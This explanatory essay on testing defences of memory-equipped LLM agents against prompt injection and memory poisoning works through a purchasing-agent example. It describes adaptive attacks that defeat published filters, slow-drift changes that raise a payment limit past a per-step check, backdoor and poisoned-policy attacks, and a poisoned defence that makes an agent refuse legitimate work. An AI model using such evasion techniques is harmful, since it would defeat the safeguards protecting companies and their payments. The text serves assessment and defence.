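A failure rate of no more than one in a million is a reasonable requirement for the purchasing agent. If every payment carried that risk, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 payments would be about 1 per cent. At ten seconds each, three million trials would take about 347 days on one machine, and a company could shorten that by running them in parallel. Finding three million attacks that really differ from one another would be much harder.

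Repeating similar attacks adds little evidence. Suppose that the 4,032 runs consisted of 84 attack scenarios, each run 48 times with different models and wordings, and that the outcome depended only on the scenario. The study would then have 84 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 3.5 per cent. The real study may have been structured differently, but Louck describes a benchmark with 12 business areas, five kinds of tool and several variants of each attack. Because the monitor applies a fixed rule, variants of one attack are likely to give the same result.

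Some trials also don't test the defence, because the agent would not have done what the attacker wanted anyway. In Louck's comparison of defences, 68 per cent of laundered attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. At that rate, the monitor would have had to intervene in about 2,740 of 4,032 runs, and the upper bound on its own failure rate would be 0.11 per cent.

A clean result needs no confidence limit when the tests cover every case. Louck checked the running monitor on all 120 configurations relevant to one property and all 64 combinations of confirming sources relevant to another. The results don't cover anything outside those two sets, such as an account number that the monitor fails to trace to its source.

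A vendor that fixes a failure must start counting trials again, because the earlier trials tested a different system. The same applies when the vendor changes its language model. Bensalem and colleagues say engineers must then estimate the failure probabilities again from new runs.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The upper limit applies to attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the tests, but an attacker looks for the ones that work. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a filter. An attacker who can try 10,000 random wordings on a copy of the filter has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and with 30,000 the chance is 95 per cent. The attacker can then send the successful wording every time, even though the filter still stops 99.99 per cent of random wordings.

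In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each one, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and ran it with plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

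The automated attacks all repeated a similar loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring the results and using the most promising candidates to produce the next round. One of the defences marks trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded against these defences in as few as 1 per cent of cases, while an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95 per cent. The researchers also held an online competition, whose more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

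These percentages do not transfer directly to memory defences. Defences based on added instructions or extra training depend on how a model responds to hostile text, so better wording can defeat them. Searching for better wording helps an attacker much less against a monitor that ignores wording and judges an entry by its origin, as long as the monitor's labels are right. The attacker would have to look for other weaknesses, such as a channel that the monitor wrongly trusts.

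Louck's tests include an attacker who knows how TMA-NM works and puts false claims of confirmation into the untrusted text. TMA-NM does not read such claims, so this attack was unlikely to succeed. A more useful test would let the attacker target the text matching that connects an account number to a memory, with many attempts and feedback after each one.

Adaptive tests of defences that use memory are still rare. One of the closest is *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), which attacks a defence that writes its own new security policies after observing an attack. The attacker uses a genuine attack to make the defence learn a bad policy, without directly changing the stored policies. The new policy still blocks the original attacks but causes a lasting loss of availability. A test that counted only successful attacks could give this defence a perfect score while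 the agent was refusing legitimate work.

### Effects that appear after the test has ended

An attack can also seem to have failed if testers stop watching too soon. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. The Regina researcher describes the work in an article republished by Stuff. The study appeared in *IEEE Access*, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

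The study covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour through much of the sequence. Checks of individual steps could miss attacks, especially backdoor and slow-drift ones, until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some sequences the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack developed fully, so a tester who stopped during the quieter stage could have concluded that the defence had worked.

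The article gives no detection rates, and simulated attacks cannot show how common such attacks are in practice. But a simple example shows how slow drift can get past a check. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes allow it to pay invoices of up to €1,000 without approval, and an attacker gets it to raise this limit by 50 per cent six times. If the check rejects a change only when it more than doubles the previous limit, it will accept all six, and the limit will end up above €11,000. If the check instead compares each new limit with the one the company originally approved, it will reject the second change, because €2,250 is more than double €1,000.

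*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general reason why such checks fail. The agent takes in the poison in one exchange and acts on it in another, so a detector that examines each exchange separately cannot connect the two. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier backdoor studies, which commonly tested a single step or component and so missed how an attack spreads through an agent's later work.

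Some detectors look at the order of events instead. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that in successful attacks on one type of agent, the agent had to call a memory-search tool before sending an email. A detector can use this sign only if the agent retrieves the email address through a visible tool call. A similar rule for payments would not help the purchasing agent, because it also searches its memory before paying genuine invoices.

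Longer tests are harder to interpret. If an agent behaves worse in its fiftieth session than in its first, the cause may be its memory or a change in the tasks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests eight memory designs with a procedure that separates these effects. A company could do something similar by saving copies of its agent's memory on several dates and having the agent do the same task with each copy.

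To find out which memory caused a bad action, testers can remove one memory at a time and repeat the run. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an airline-booking example in which a suspicious-looking memory was a decoy. Only neutralising a normal-looking memory, which contained a malicious payment destination, changed what the agent did. Testing memories one at a time takes an extra run for each memory the agent retrieved. It can also miss poison in two memories, because removing one leaves the other.

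### Three checks that must all hold

An agent can fail in several ways, so a company may test its protections separately and then combine the results. Bensalem and colleagues propose doing this with three layers of checks.

The first layer checks a plan against the user's request, the organisation's policies and ethical rules before the robot observes its surroundings. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is permitted to work in current conditions. The third monitors physical execution, for example with control barrier functions. In the paper's care-home example, the second layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is in progress, and the third stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

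Each layer comes with a contract, meaning a probability bound and the assumption it depends on. What one layer guarantees becomes the assumption of the next. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the three layers do their jobs. The simplest bound on the whole system is then

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

With illustrative reliabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, the three layers have failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005. In the worst case, no two layers fail in the same task, so at least one fails in 3.5 per cent of tasks and the system is safe in the other 96.5 per cent. If failures overlap, the system is safe more often, but in no more than 98 per cent of tasks, the reliability of the weakest layer. If failures are independent, the system is safe in 96.53 per cent of tasks, so assuming independence barely improves on the worst case here.

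A bound of 0.965 still allows 350 unsafe tasks in 10,000, and the company has to support it with tests. To be 95 per cent confident in all three reliabilities together, it can divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. It then needs 408 independent trials without a failure for the first layer, 203 for the second and 817 for the third.

Information about simultaneous failures can improve the bound, but the paper's second formula uses it incorrectly. The formula adds the joint failure probabilities of all three pairs of layers to the simple bound, and the paper calls the result a lower bound. When all three layers can fail together, this adds too much and gives an upper bound. With the paper's reliabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the simple bound is 0.770 and the second formula gives 0.830, which is above the paper's exact value of 0.826. Adding only two of the three pairs gives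 a valid lower bound of 0.810.

The paper prefers a formula that takes the layers in order:

P(safe) = P(1 holds) × P(2 holds, given 1) × P(3 holds, given 1 and 2)

This formula is also exact, and it can show whether the first layer makes the later layers' work easier by removing bad plans. But the paper's illustrative numbers give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, not 0.826. Both formulas describe the same probability, so their input estimates must be inconsistent. Without better data, we can recommend only the simple bound.

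### Whether one layer can ever be enough

Bensalem and colleagues claim that a single layer is "categorically insufficient" for safety. Their argument depends on when information becomes available. Two runs may start with the same request and plan, but the room may be open in one and closed in the other. A check based only on the plan cannot distinguish them. Two runs in the same room may also differ in how the arm moves, which nobody can observe before it starts moving.

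This is a good argument against relying on one early check. The stronger claim follows from three requirements in the paper's appendix: the system must approve the plan before execution, judge the surroundings from actual observations, and judge the movement while it takes place. Meeting all three requires checks at three different times. If one program performs them all, the paper still counts it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the result is about the timing of checks, not the number of components. The appendix also makes a more modest claim than the main text, saying that certification with one layer is not logically impossible under every definition.

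The argument is weaker for the purchasing agent. When the agent calls the payment tool, the monitor already has access to the invoice, the supplier register and any approvals. A payment has no movement to correct once it is under way, so one check at this point can enforce the rule about account numbers. A robot inside a locked cage might also need fewer checks, since a fixed barrier can protect people however the arm moves. The paper rejects such worst-case limits as too conservative for practical use, which is reasonable for a care robot but not necessarily for robots doing other jobs.

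The paper's empirical support is also indirect. It cites a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent for safety, and acknowledges that this does not prove its case. A direct test would compare systems with one, two and three layers on the same tasks.

The paper responds to several alternative views, including the view that developers could train safety into the model itself. The researchers consider training a useful complement to separate checks but doubt that it can replace them, because an assessor has to be able to certify the system. They also address the view that guarantees should be absolute instead of probabilistic. They agree that absolute guarantees are better where possible, but argue that a language model and a changing environment make them unrealistic for a whole system. An absolute guarantee could still be possible for one component, such as a payment monitor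 that never approves an unlisted account without permission.

They also accept that three checks take time and that a system could be safe by refusing everything. They limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan and leave the balance between safety and useful work largely to future research.

### Dependent data, drift and several agents

The clean-trial counts above assume independent trials, but an agent's steps depend on what happened earlier. If a false note affects 50 steps in one session, a tester who counts them as 50 independent observations will overstate the evidence. Bensalem and colleagues discuss statistical methods that allow some dependence, but say that none yet handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and shared failures together. Counting each complete session as one trial is safer, although sessions that share a memory are still dependent.

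Conditions also change after testing. In an ordinary contract, the guarantee no longer applies once its assumption is false. The researchers propose contracts in which a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantee by a correspondingly small amount. This requires a way to measure the departure. Distance works for a robot's position, but no one has an adequate measure for the meaning of an agent's plan. For example, changing one digit of an account number in a plan may make it refer to a different person's account.

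Adding a second agent creates another gap, because the first layer checks a plan against one human user's request and does not check whether messages from other agents are trustworthy. The purchasing agent and the scheduling agent could each follow their instructions correctly while one passed the other a false account number. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction between agents back to an authorised person. That layer would also have to cover factual claims, because the false account number can arrive without any instruction.

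### Redundant checks and shared blind spots

The three layers protect against different failures, so the system needs all of them to work. Two filters that look for the same poisoned note are redundant, because the company is protected if either one catches it. Their combined failure rate is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks together miss only 1 per cent if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they still miss 10 per cent together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they miss 5.5 per cent.

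Shared failures therefore have opposite effects in the two arrangements. When every check must hold, overlapping failures mean that fewer tasks are affected, provided each layer's own failure rate stays the same. Redundant checks let an attack through only when they fail together, so overlap makes them less effective. An assessor who uses the wrong formula could mistake a dangerous overlap for a benefit.

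Existing tests suggest that different checks can easily miss the same problems. Gao and colleagues found that defences which screen entries as they are written admit records that look harmless then but become harmful later, so a second filter at the same stage is likely to miss many of the same records. In Shen and colleagues' study of revoked memories, the reviewing agent that shared the first agent's memory repeated 96 per cent of that agent's unsafe choices.

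Using a different language model for each check may help, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data and would all be judging the same plan. They recommend basing the motion check on a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model. For payments, the supplier register can be the separate check, as long as the note cannot influence it.

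Even if two filters rarely miss the same poisoned entries in ordinary tests, that may change when an adaptive attacker searches for text that gets past both. A random sample is least likely to contain such text. A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 3 per cent of genuine entries, the two together may block up to 6 per cent.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who reads that a product stopped every attack should ask:

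1. What counted as a successful attack? *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts only attacks that get through writing, retrieval and use, and a rate for one stage cannot be compared with that.
2. How many trials were independent, and how many of the attacks would have worked without the defence? The upper limit should use those numbers.
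3. Could the attackers study the defence, see the results of their attempts and try again? How much time and computing power did they have?
4. How many later sessions did the testers follow, and what was already in the memory? As Sunil and colleagues found, an empty memory can make an attack look much more dangerous than it is in normal use.
5. If there is a proof, does it cover the running software or only a model of it? Who checked that origin labels, registers and approvals are correct in this company?
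6. Which checks must all work, and which are backups for one another? For the backups, how many attacks did both miss?
7. How much genuine work did the defence block, and can an attacker cause it to block more?
8. What has changed since the tests? A new model, tool, supplier process or connection to another agent may require new ones.
9. Which event would show that the guarantee has failed, and who would notice it? For a payment to the wrong account, the company should not have to wait for the supplier to complain.
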